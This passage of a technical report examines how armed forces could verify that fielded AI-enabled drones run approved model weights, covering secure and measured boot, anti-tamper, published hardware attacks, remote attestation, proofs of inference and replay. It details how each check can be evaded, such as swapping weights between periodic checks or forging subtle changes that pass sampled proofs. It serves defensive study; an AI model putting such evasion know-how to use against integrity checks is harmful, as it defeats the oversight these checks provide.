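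But a log doesn't block anything, and TanStack's malicious releases looked normal in it. A programme could require depots to wait 48 hours after a log entry before installing the release. People discovered the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks in less time than that, but the ASUS and SolarWinds attacks took far longer to discover, and the wait would delay every urgent fix by two days. The people who raised the alarm about Ultralytics had already installed the software. If every depot only waits, nobody will find anything, so somebody has to open and test each release during those 48 hours.

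A closed log keeps an adversary from learning when new versions come out, but it has fewer readers who could notice if its operator showed one list to the drones and another to the auditors. To guard against this, the programme office, the test organisation and an outside auditor could each keep a copy and regularly compare roots. An ally that bought the same drone could join them, since a root reveals nothing about the files.

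### Separate build and signing environments

The TanStack attackers could take the signing credential because the build and signing ran in the same environment. A problem in the build can't expose the key if signing happens on a separate machine that runs no build code and receives only hashes.

That alone would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the signing machine would have received the hash of the malicious update and signed it like any other. The signing machine also needs a rule for refusing requests. For instance, it could sign a hash only after two separate build systems have reported it and the test organisation has confirmed that it tested that exact file.

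### What carries over to model weights

Transparency logs and separate signing work unchanged for model weights because both use only hashes. Build records must list different things, such as the training data and settings. Tan and colleagues propose a check that reads these records and allows, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters a trusted system. It would also reject file formats that can run code when the model loads. They acknowledge that such checks can't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

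Independent rebuilding only partly carries over to models. A second team can quickly repeat the compression of a finished model, and often its compilation too if it reuses the recorded build choices, but repeating the training costs far more. Repeating the compression and compilation is still worthwhile because an attacker who controls the packaging machine could swap the model after testing.

A matching rebuild also gives less assurance for a model than for a program, because a reviewer can look for malicious lines in source code but not in weights. The software around the model doesn't have this problem. The malicious code at Ultralytics, for example, was in ordinary Python files, which a second team could have rebuilt and compared before release.

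## Building hardware that loads only approved software

A signature protects a drone only if the drone checks it, and someone who can replace the program that does the checking can make the drone accept any software. Designers therefore put the first check in a part of the chip that nobody can change after manufacture, and each program that passes then checks the next.

### From power-on to a loaded model

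On one of the example drones, start-up might go like this:

1. The processor runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently into the chip. The factory also burned a hash of the authority's public key into fuses, tiny links that can change only once.
2. This program reads the boot loader and the public key from storage. It compares the key with the fuses, uses the key to check the boot loader's signature, and runs the boot loader only if both checks pass.
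3. The boot loader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system starts the model loader, which checks the signatures on the manifest.
5. The model loader hashes the weights, settings and other files, compares the results with the manifest, and copies the weights to the chip that runs the network.

The fixed program and the fuses are the root of trust, the small part of the hardware whose correctness everyone has to assume. The fuses hold a hash of the public key to save space. A public key for the version of ML-DSA that the NSA requires is 2,592 bytes, while its SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes.

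Designers keep the fixed program short because a flaw in it undermines every later check and can be repaired only by replacing the chip, whereas an update can repair a flaw in the model loader. They also have to close the debugging connections that engineers use in the factory, because these can bypass the checks and reach the chip's memory. The chip maker Microchip offers locks that disable debugging features and permanently shut off factory test modes.

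### Secure boot and measured boot

The steps above describe secure boot. Measured boot records a hash of each component it loads, whether or not it blocks any of them. Secure boot alone would accept the old version on the six drones from the repair depot, but measured boot would record a different hash on those six than on the other 394.

The record sits in a protected register that starts at zero when the power comes on. Software can't write a value into it directly. It can only submit a measurement, which is the hash of the next component, and the hardware then applies this rule:

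new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

Real values are too long to follow by eye, so the table uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The measurements are 12 for the boot loader, 45 for the operating system and 83 for the model.

| Start-up | After one component | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved components in the approved order | 12 | 29 | 86 |
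| Model loaded before the operating system | 12 | 67 | 14 |
| Altered boot loader (13 instead of 12) | 13 | 36 | 35 |
| Altered model (84 instead of 83) | 12 | 29 | 87 |

The order matters because a program that starts early can interfere with whatever loads after it. The drone also keeps an ordinary list of the measurements, so a checker can redo the calculation and see which component changed.

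With the toy rule, an intruder could easily work out a measurement that brings the value back to 86. Nobody has a practical way to do this with SHA-256, so malicious code that starts late can add to the record but can't restore the approved value. A corrupt boot loader is more dangerous, because it can submit the approved measurements while loading something else. Measured boot therefore needs a root of trust to measure the first program. It also needs a checker to examine the record, which a drone can send from a distance.

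### Chips that hold keys and records

Many office computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or part of a chip that contains such registers and stores keys. A TPM can also seal a key, releasing it only when the registers hold chosen values. If the authority encrypts the weights and seals the key to the approved operating system and model loader, a drone with altered versions of either can't decrypt the model. Approved updates to those programs also change the register values, so the depot has to reseal the key for each update or the drone won't be able to decrypt the model.

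DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) suits devices too small or cheap for a TPM. The factory gives each device a secret number. At power-on, the hardware combines the secret with the hash of the first program, passes the result to that program, and hides the original until the next restart. Each program then does the same for the one after it. If any program has changed, the device ends up with a different final secret and can't authenticate as running the approved version.

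A secure element is a small hardened chip, like the one in a bank card, that stores keys and signs data with them. It makes the keys hard to steal. But unless designers connect it to the start-up checks, it can't detect what the main processor has loaded, so a corrupted processor could still get signatures from it.

Some weapons use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a design file. If such a chip runs the network, the design file belongs in the manifest. *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the protections on Xilinx's UltraScale family, which can require encryption, a signature or both. With encryption alone, the chip uses the same secret key to decrypt the design and authenticate it, so anyone who extracts the key can make a design that the chip will accept. With a signature, the chip needs to hold only a hash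 of the public key, which an attacker can't use to sign a design.

Many processors also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the software, including the operating system, can't read or alter. On small devices this area is often tiny. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes low-end Arm processors with tens of kilobytes of protected working memory, while even compact models need orders of magnitude more.

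### When nothing checks the model file

Start-up checks often end at the operating system. The model tends to come from a different team and change more frequently, so engineers may keep it in ordinary, writable storage. A drone can then pass every start-up check and still load a model that nobody approved.

VECODI, a design by Kiri and colleagues, assumes that secure boot covers the code in the protected area, but that the model and the program that runs it sit outside, in ordinary memory. The protected area therefore controls access to that memory. Users have to trust about 96 percent less code than with earlier designs, and each run takes 0.83 milliseconds longer. The team tested VECODI on one small development board, and the design does not cover physical attacks.

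A simpler remedy for the example drone is to include the model loader in the part of the operating system that secure boot checks, and to have the loader refuse any file that fails verification. Linux can also check each block of storage against a hash tree whenever it reads the block, which catches changes made after start-up. Neither measure protects the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. The GPU hashing that Spoczynski and Melara propose would help there, but they expected hardware-backed proof of the result to depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology, unreleased when they wrote, that extends a server's protected environment to attached GPUs.

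The authority can easily test whether a drone's secure boot covers the model by changing one byte of the weights on a test drone and restarting it. If the drone starts normally, the model is not covered. The same test works for the settings file.

### Anti-tamper in weapons

All these checks assume that the chip works as designed. An enemy with a captured drone can open the case and interfere with the electronics, so armed forces add anti-tamper measures. The Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* lists four approaches: deter, impede, detect and respond. It describes the goal as preventing or delaying the exploitation of "critical program information", the department's term for the technology that gives a weapon its advantage. Delay can be enough if the information is out of date by the time an enemy extracts it.

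The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) directive, last amended in December 2020, sets anti-tamper policy and makes the Secretary of the Air Force the executive agent for it. According to a July 2024 notice from AFA, an association that supports the US Air Force and Space Force, the mission of the executive agent's office includes impeding technology transfer, stopping "the alteration of system capabilities" and preventing countermeasures. Most of this is about keeping secrets. A drone that erases its weights on capture may protect secrets well even if it never checked that the weights were approved.

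Coverage also depends on what officials consider critical. *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the definition of "critical" was subjective and could lead to different conclusions. In 2008 GAO reported that DOD still lacked departmentwide direction. These findings predate the 2015 directive and may not describe current practice, but the same problem could arise with AI if one programme counts its model weights as critical and another doesn't.

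Outsiders can't judge how well the anti-tamper measures work. Slides from a 2022 event held by NDIA, a defence industry association, mention special classification guides for anti-tamper, which set out what programmes must keep secret. The secrecy makes sense, since an enemy would benefit from knowing which sensors a drone has, but it means most public evidence comes from commercial chips that researchers can buy.

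### Sensors and key erasure

*NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how such sensors work on FPGAs. They monitor conditions such as the supply voltage, temperature and clock (the regular pulse that drives the chip's circuits). If a reading leaves the permitted range, the chip can overwrite its keys. Erasing a 32-byte key is much faster than erasing 500 MB of weights, and it makes encrypted weights just as unreadable. This works only if the sensor detects the attack and the chip finishes the erasure before the attacker gets the secret.

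Sensors drift as chips age. Cetin and colleagues ran an AMD chip for 535 hours at high temperature and raised voltage to speed up ageing. One type of sensor's reading fell by 44 percent, mostly in the first 100 hours, while another's fell by 2.6 percent. The chip's built-in temperature sensor was giving invalid readings by hour 36, and no alarm went off. The experiment did not test whether the drift would let an attack through, and a drone that is stored switched off for years would probably age differently. The results still give armed forces a reason to test the sensors during maintenance instead of relying on the factory settings.

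More sensitive sensors cause more false alarms. If the fleet makes 400 flights a day and each has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering an erasure by mistake, a drone will lose its keys every two and a half days on average.

### One key for each drone

If all 400 drones shared a secret key, an enemy who extracted it from one could use it against the other 399. The factory can avoid this by giving each drone its own key. Microchip's *Secure Initial Key Loading* (2025) describes several chip families in which every chip has a unique factory key that lets customers load their own keys securely.

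The authority can give each of the 400 drones its own key and still encrypt the 500 MB model only once. It encrypts the model with a release key, then encrypts the release key separately for each drone. At 32 bytes per drone, this adds about 12.8 kilobytes for the whole fleet. An enemy who breaks into one drone can still read that release's weights, which are the same on every drone. But they can't impersonate the other drones, and they can't use the captured drone's key to read later releases if the authority stops encrypting new release keys for that drone.

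### Flaws in programmable chips

A dispute over a chip with military uses became public in 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Microsemi. According to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*, they concluded that the backdoor could be used to reprogram supposedly secure memory and learn about the chip's internal logic.

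Microsemi said at first that it could not confirm or deny the claims. Evertiq (2012) reports that on 31 May the company stated that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". The company also said it checked that the factory test function was disabled in shipped devices, which led SecurityWeek to ask what kind of device the researchers had used. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov links to a reply to the company and says that he and his co-author presented their paper that September. For a buyer, a factory test function that someone can re-enable is as dangerous as a deliberate backdoor.

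Ender and colleagues found a way around the signature check on Xilinx's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, using only purchased chips and public documents. No update can fix the flaw because it is in the hardware, but customers can avoid it by turning on both encryption and signatures. With their search method, the team also rediscovered Starbleed, an earlier attack that broke the design encryption on Xilinx's older 7-Series chips.

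*Chypnosis* (2025) defeated tamper sensors and key erasure, leaving secrets on the chip for an attacker to read. Microchip responded in *PSIRT-118* (2025) by advising customers to add a clock monitor and an erasure circuit that works without the clock. The company considered theft of the keys that protect design files extremely unlikely, partly because customers rarely load designs and usually do so in a trusted place. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a key that decrypts the model every time a drone starts.

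*Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the recommended type of defence can fail in the cold. On an AMD chip, it detected the attack at room temperature but missed it at low temperature, and so did not erase the secret key. The paper uses military drones to illustrate why temperature alarms are difficult to set. An alarm that treats cold as an attack could erase the keys of a drone flying in the Arctic. In the team's test, adding small heating circuits around the sensor restored the protection but raised the chip's core power use from about 30 to 323 milliwatts while the heaters were on.

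### Physical attacks on server processors

A command post might run a larger model on a server and rely on the processor's protected environment. In 2025 researchers defeated these environments on Intel and AMD servers with cheap equipment, though earlier research had put its cost at about $170,000. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham said their attack, Battering RAM, left no trace. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the keys that Intel machines, even fully updated ones, use to prove what they are running. With these keys, they could run work on unprotected GPUs while passing NVIDIA's check for protected ones. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

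| Attack | What it defeated | Access needed | Cost | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chypnosis, 2025 | Sensors and key erasure on programmable chips | Possession of the device | Laboratory tools rent for a few hundred dollars an hour | Microchip recommended extra circuits |
| Chypothermia, 2026 | Similar protections, including the newer clock monitor | Possession of the device | Same | AMD and Microchip acknowledged the report |
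| Battering RAM, 2025 | Protected environments on Intel and AMD servers | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Both said such attacks were out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Protected environments on newer Intel and AMD servers | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Both said such attacks were out of scope |

Intel (2025) said that an integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update to current processors could not fix the memory encryption. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December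 2025 for a different attack that also required physical access, so makers sometimes go beyond their stated limits.

The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but a weapon's designers have to plan for its capture, so a drone should not depend on these environments alone. They are safer to use in a command-post server if guards control access to it. The force can also keep a list of the individual processors it owns and give secrets only to those, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Guards don't stop every attack. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's protected environment that uses malicious motherboard firmware.

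### Boot code and kernels with mathematical proofs

Engineers can remove many software flaws from the start-up chain through formal verification. They write a precise description of what a program must do, then construct a computer-checked proof that the program meets that description for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for its 8,700 lines of code ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. At that rate, a 2,000-line model loader would take about four and a half person-years, which a large weapons programme could afford.

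DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on aircraft in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, where seL4 separated critical functions from the rest. Hired attackers who started with control of a less critical part of Little Bird's computer failed to reach the flight controls. The trial showed that a verified kernel can contain an intruder on a military aircraft, but it did not involve checking a neural network's weights.

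AI is reducing the effort such proofs take. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm in this work because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of the work and make it easier for non-experts.

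A proof covers only the properties stated in it. A program proven not to crash from memory errors on inputs up to a certain size may still crash on larger ones. A loader proven to accept only files with valid signatures will still accept the old version on the six depot drones, because nobody included a rule about withdrawn versions. The proof also doesn't show that the approved model recognises vehicles correctly.

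Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described, so they don't rule out physical attacks that make a processor malfunction. The seL4 proof assumes that other chips don't have unrestricted write access to the computer's memory. GPUs often do, so the example drone would also need hardware that limits which parts of memory its GPU can access.

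## Asking a fielded system what it is running

Secure boot and measured boot happen inside the drone, where nobody outside can see the result. Remote attestation sends that result to a distant checker. The drone's root of trust signs a report of what the drone has loaded, and the checker compares the report with the manifest.

### The exchange

For one of the example drones, the exchange before a flight might go like this:

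1. A depot computer picks a random 256-bit number and sends it to the drone.
2. The drone's root of trust signs the number together with its start-up measurements, using a private key that only this drone holds.
3. The drone returns the measurements, the number and the signature.
4. The depot computer checks the signature with the drone's public key and confirms that the number is the one it just sent.
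5. It compares the measurements with the values in the manifest and passes the drone only if they match.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* condenses the drone's part into one formula:

attestation = sign(private key; hash of the code, random number)

With SHA-384 and the ML-DSA signatures that the NSA requires, a minimal reply takes about 4.7 kB, so replies from all 400 drones would total 1.9 MB. Each part of the exchange blocks a different attack.

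| Part | Attack it blocks | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random number | Replaying an old report | An intruder saves a good report on Monday, loads another model on Tuesday and sends Monday's report |
| Signature from a protected key | Inventing a report | Any computer that knows the approved hashes can send them |
| A separate key for each drone | Borrowing another drone's reply | An altered drone forwards the question to an unaltered one |
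| Measurement by the root of trust | Misreporting by corrupt software | A malicious loader submits the approved hash and loads something else |
| Comparison with the manifest | Accepting an honest report of the wrong version | The six drones from the repair depot pass with their old model |

The random number also has to be too long to guess. If it had only 16 bits, there would be 65,536 possible questions. At one question per second, an intruder could collect a signed reply to each of them in about 18 hours while the drone still ran the approved version, then use those replies after changing the model.

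### Who does what

*RFC 9334*, an IETF architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in such an exchange. The drone is the attester and the depot computer is the verifier. The approving authority is the reference value provider, because it supplies the approved hashes. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the drone's key belongs to genuine hardware. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to launch.

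Separating the verifier from the relying party lets two units treat the same result differently. A training unit might fly a drone with an outdated map file, while a combat unit might ground it. The relying party can also be a machine. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, dangerous industrial equipment accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. A drone's weapon-release circuit could apply the same rule to the computer that picks targets.

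A drone may contain several computers, and each one needs checking. If only the flight computer supplied evidence, somebody could replace the vision board and the drone would still pass. Birkholz and colleagues call a system made of several computers a composite device. One computer, the lead attester, collects signed evidence from the others and sends everything to the verifier with a description of how the parts fit together.

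### If someone alters the list of approved values

An enemy who can edit the verifier's lists doesn't need to tamper with the attestation process. If they add a malicious model's hash to the list of approved hashes, a drone running that model will pass with an accurate report. Deleting the approved hash would make all 400 drones fail and might ground the fleet. Adding a false key to the list of genuine devices would let an imitation drone pass.

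*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati et al., 2024), an IETF draft on how to format such lists, notes that a verifier needs trusted reference values and endorsements as well as fresh evidence. It lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible providers. The choice of provider matters for a weapon because, if the manufacturer supplies the values, a pass shows only that the drone runs what the manufacturer currently lists.

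The authority's signatures on the manifest solve most of this problem, provided the verifier checks them every time it uses the manifest. The list of device keys needs a signature too. The verifier must also know which signed manifest is current.

Signatures don't help if someone has corrupted the verifier's program, which could then report a pass for every drone. A second verifier, run by the test organisation, could send questions to some drones and compare its results with the first verifier's. The depot could also keep a test drone with one deliberately altered file and check that the verifier rejects it.

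### The gap between the check and the action

Attestation describes what the drone loaded, as it was at load time. If a drone passes at 08:00 and marks an ambulance as a troop carrier at 08:40, the 08:00 report doesn't show what produced that decision. Kiri and colleagues likewise say that attestation certifies the installed software but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

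One reason is that the contents of memory can change after start-up. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that flaws are common in widely used machine-learning libraries, and that an attacker may replace weights after the device has measured them. Repeating the attestation wouldn't reveal the replacement if the drone only signs the values it recorded at start-up.

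The drone could hash the weights in memory again during the flight. If it does so once a minute and a malicious program swaps in other weights for ten seconds, a momentary check has about a one in six chance of catching the swap. The chance is lower if the program can tell when a check is coming and restore the approved weights first.

A drone may also carry several approved models, such as one for daylight pictures and one for infrared. The attestation report lists both, and their hashes match the approved ones, but it doesn't show which model examined a given picture.

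A system with several models may use a small program called a router to choose between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite recent research in which attackers manipulated a router's choices without modifying the models or the code. On the example drone, somebody might cover a light sensor so that the router sends daylight pictures to the infrared model. The drone would then be using the wrong model even though every file still matched the manifest.

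### Proof of execution on a small device

A proof of execution ties an output to the program that produced it. The verifier sends a challenge and names a program. The root of trust makes sure the program runs from start to finish without interference, then signs the challenge, the program's identity and its output together. If something stops the run early, the device produces no signature.

In VECODI, Kiri and colleagues' June 2026 design, a single program reads the camera and immediately runs the model on the picture. The signature therefore covers the reading of the sensor, the code, the model and the result. The verifier can check the signature without seeing the picture, which would help if the picture were classified. A counter replaces the random number, so the verifier must learn the counter's current value from someone it trusts.

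The team tested this on a small development board that classified pictures from a camera with a 76 KB network. In the main timing test, one run took 1,162 milliseconds and signing added 230, or about 20 percent. The board rejected a replayed request, a request beyond the permitted number of runs and a request with a forged model identity, though the team tried each attack only once.

Using this on a drone would raise several problems. The 500 MB example model is about 6,500 times larger than the one in the test. The board also doesn't run any other task while the model runs, so a drone would need a separate chip to keep it flying. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention a related design, PEARTS, that keeps such proofs valid on devices that have to run urgent tasks on time.

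The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the model produces its output. A corrupt flight computer could receive a signed "ambulance" label and attack anyway. To prevent that, the weapon-release circuit would have to check the signature itself and release the weapon only if the signed output permits the attack. Even then, an enemy could put a decoy in front of the camera, because the signature shows only that the camera supplied the picture.

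### Linking outputs to models on a server

EVOLVE (Chantasantitam and colleagues, November 2026) extends proof of execution to servers, where several models may share memory and program libraries. The system could suit a command post better than a drone.

Before deployment, a modified compiler inserts a check at nearly every point where the software writes to memory or jumps to an address that it works out while running. A small monitor then handles these checks. When a user requests a particular model, the monitor lets only that model write to the output area, and it keeps four flags:

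- the requested model started
- it finished
- no forbidden write occurred
- no forbidden jump occurred

The processor's attestation report then includes the input, the output and all four flags. If any flag is wrong, the verifier rejects the answer. This check works even when one machine holds several models, because a different model can't produce the answer without making a flag wrong. The check doesn't show that the user, or a router acting for the user, requested the right model.

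The delay depends on how often a model writes to memory, because each write triggers a check that takes about half a microsecond. With these checks, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees, which are simple branching models, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long, but the delays were at most 1.9 milliseconds.

The largest model in the tests was 29 MB, and everything ran on an Intel server processor. The monitor can't detect writes that a GPU makes, so it couldn't yet protect the example drone's model if that ran on a GPU. The software running above the monitor also had no full operating system, which most command-post systems would need. The team mathematically proved the monitor's individual policy checks, but not the monitor as a whole, and left physical attacks out of scope.

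### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Unlike the methods described so far, a zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't depend on trusted hardware in the device. It shows mathematically that a model with certain hidden weights turns a given input into a given output. The verifier needs the input, the output, the model's structure and a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The authority would have to record that commitment in the manifest when it approves the model.

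The difficulty is that proofs are slow to generate. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured an existing system, zkGPT, on the small language model GPT-2. The model took 94.55 milliseconds to generate its response for 64 tokens (pieces of text), and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Proving also needed 240.5 GB of memory on a machine with 192 processor cores. The extra cores hardly helped, since the same proof took 160.5 seconds on 16 cores.

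Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof into 12 parts that the machine can work on at the same time. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so nobody can join parts from two different calculations. Running the parts at the same time cut the time to 30.6 seconds. Running them one after another reduced the memory to 31.9 GB but took 288.5 seconds.

Image networks, which are closer to the drone's model, are also slow to prove. For one called VGG16, the time per proof fell from 67.0 to 20.6 seconds, while checking took about a millisecond. A drone that examined ten pictures a second on a 20-minute flight would need 12,000 proofs, one per picture. At 20.6 seconds each, they would keep the 192-core machine busy for almost three days.

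A force could save the pictures and, after the flight, generate proofs only for the few that led to an attack. But Sanjaya and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to hold the weights can run the model again instead. The proofs are therefore more useful to an ally or inspector who may not see the weights. They also don't show that a picture came from the drone's camera, so the drone would still need trusted hardware to sign each picture.

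### Checking a random path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster method that checks only a small part of the calculation. While the model runs, the device records the value of every neuron, the small unit of calculation in a network. It puts these values into a hash tree and sends the root with its answer. The verifier chooses what to check only after receiving the root, as with training logs, and here picks a random path from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the device reveals the values and weights that feed into it, and the verifier repeats the neuron's calculation.

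The team first considered checking randomly chosen neurons, but two models often differ only in their later layers, so checking an early layer could easily miss the substitution. Checking a path always includes the later layers, because a path passes through every layer.

On the language model Llama-2-7B, recording and committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388.3 seconds on the same computer. Checking took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for the zero-knowledge proof. The commitment-based proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB, and it reveals some of the weights.

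The experiments give good evidence that the method detects a substantially different model. The team compared two image networks, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, along 176,100 paths, and found measurable differences on every one. They then tried to forge the internal values of Llama-2-7B, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler forgery could go undetected. If an attacker falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single path has a 0.02 percent chance of including it. Checking 1,000 paths raises that chance to about 22 percent but would require up to 3.4 GB of proof data. A buyer worried about a careless or dishonest substitution could use this method, but it offers much less protection against a saboteur who changes as little as possible.

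### Replaying the inputs on a trusted copy

The simplest check is to save the drone's images and its model's outputs, then run the same images through an approved copy of the model on the ground. A difference in the outputs shows that something went wrong, whether the cause was a swapped model, altered memory or a routing error. The ground copy should run on the same type of board, since a different chip may round numbers differently.

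Replay needs a lot of storage but little computing. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 640 pixels takes up about 1.2 MB, so the 12,000 images from a 20-minute flight would take up about 15 GB. One board on the ground could replay them in 20 minutes.

Replaying every picture from the flight is worthwhile because if an altered model gives a different answer on only one picture in 1,000, a random sample of 100 would probably miss the change. Even a full replay can miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the flight, although in that case the backdoor hasn't yet affected any decision.

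The log is the weak point, because a compromised drone could run the approved model to fill the log while acting on another model's outputs. A separate trusted chip could record images as they leave the camera and commands as they reach the flight controls. It could sign the log and number every entry so that deletions would leave gaps. Investigators could then run the approved software on the recorded images and check whether it produces the recorded commands.

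Replay also comes too late to stop a bad attack, and a drone that destroys itself on its target destroys its log too. If it still has a connection, it could transmit the picture and answer that led to its final decision.

If two laboratories replay the same picture and disagree, they can find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the stretch of calculation in dispute, as with training checkpoints. Anchuri and colleagues describe such a procedure for a model's answers. The procedure assumes that at least one side is honest. Finding the disputed step in a calculation of 250 million steps would take 28 rounds.

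### Comparing the methods

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use, based on four commercial providers. It rates both proofs of inference and signed certificates for each output as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away. These ratings concern large cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to weapons. The last column of the table is an estimate for an embedded weapon, based on the experiments above.

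| Method | What a pass establishes | Delay | Hardware needed | Readiness for an embedded weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The approved files were loaded | Usually under a second, plus any new hashing | Root of trust with its own key | Highest; suitable chips and standards exist |
| Proof of execution (Kiri and colleagues) | This code and model produced this output from the sensor | 230 ms to sign | Small processor with a protected area | Prototype on a camera board with a 76 KB model |
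| Output linking (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | The requested model produced this output | Up to 1.9 ms per request | Server processor with a protected environment | Low; no GPU support |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Sanjaya and colleagues) | The committed weights give this output for this input | 20.6 s for VGG16, 30.6 s for GPT-2 | 192-core server, but no trusted hardware | Very low on board; possible afterwards for a few outputs |
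| Sampled proof (Anchuri and colleagues) | A very different model is unlikely | 5.8 ms to commit | Ordinary GPU and memory for the recorded values | Low; subtle changes can pass |
| Replay | The approved copy gives the same outputs for the logged inputs | Minutes to hours after the flight | Storage and a trusted recorder | Fairly high if the drone returns or transmits its log |

Among the newer methods, the one by Kiri and colleagues has come closest to a realistic test, because it ran on a small, cheap processor with a camera, while the other experiments used servers or desktop computers. The test still didn't include the vibration and physical attacks that a weapon would face, and the model was much smaller than a weapon's would be.

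Attestation before each flight and replay afterwards would be a practical start for the example fleet, since neither requires a new kind of processor. Signed outputs would be worth adding first at the weapon-release circuit, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

The value of these methods also depends on who controls the drone. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself and wants to cheat. An armed force checking its own drones mostly deals with cooperative units, but a treaty inspector may face such a state.

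## Checking when there is no connection

Attestation works only if the drone and the verifier can exchange messages. Near the front they often can't, because the enemy is jamming the radio, the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection, or the drone is out of range. The link can also fail without enemy action. Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption* describes an outage of about two and a half hours, apparently caused by a software fault at the satellite operator, that cut battlefield communications across parts of the front.

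### What fails without a link

A distant verifier that can't send a fresh random number needs another way to distinguish a new report from a recording. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) also allows synchronised clocks or epoch IDs, which are markers that a server sends out from time to time. A drone keeping radio silence can still listen, so it could put the latest marker in a signed report and hand it over after landing. The marker would show that the drone made the report after the server broadcast the marker. The IETF's draft standard *Epoch Markers* (2026) defines such markers.

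Revocation notices may not arrive either. If a drone receives none, the authority may have sent none, or the enemy may have jammed one.

Jamming also cuts off GPS, which many systems use for the time, and spoofing (broadcasting false satellite signals) can make the time wrong. Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) describes a civilian case in which a false time far in the future invalidated digital certificates on an aircraft. Many GPS receivers will move their clocks forward but not back, so the error can outlast the spoofing. Engineers had to reload several systems on one aircraft, which was out of service for two weeks.

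Lack of a connection also delays urgent fixes, which units at the front need often. According to TechRadar's *The second life of drones*, a drone frequency that stayed usable for six months in 2023 now lasts three months or less in some areas. Models also go out of date. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all the stations remotely. A station without a link would keep the old software until somebody visited it.

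### Using a slow radio link

Sometimes a link still works but carries very little data. Suppose the 400 drones share one radio channel of 2,400 bits per second. One 4,627-byte ML-DSA signature (37,016 bits) takes about 15 seconds to send. The table leaves out pauses, repeats and the measurements.

| Message | Total size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 replies with 96-byte signatures | 38 kB | About 2 minutes |
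| 400 replies with ML-DSA signatures | 1.85 MB | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| One signed summary of the whole fleet | 4.7 kB | 16 seconds |
| A revocation notice with three ML-DSA signatures, broadcast to all drones | 14 kB | 47 seconds |
| A new 500 MB model, broadcast to all drones | 500 MB | 19 days |

The 96-byte signatures are of the elliptic-curve type that the NSA is phasing out. Replacing them with quantum-resistant signatures would lengthen the check from two minutes to most of two hours, blocking the channel for that time. A local computer could instead check the drones by cable and send a summary with one bit for each drone. The summary takes 50 bytes plus one signature, but the distant verifier then has to trust the local computer.

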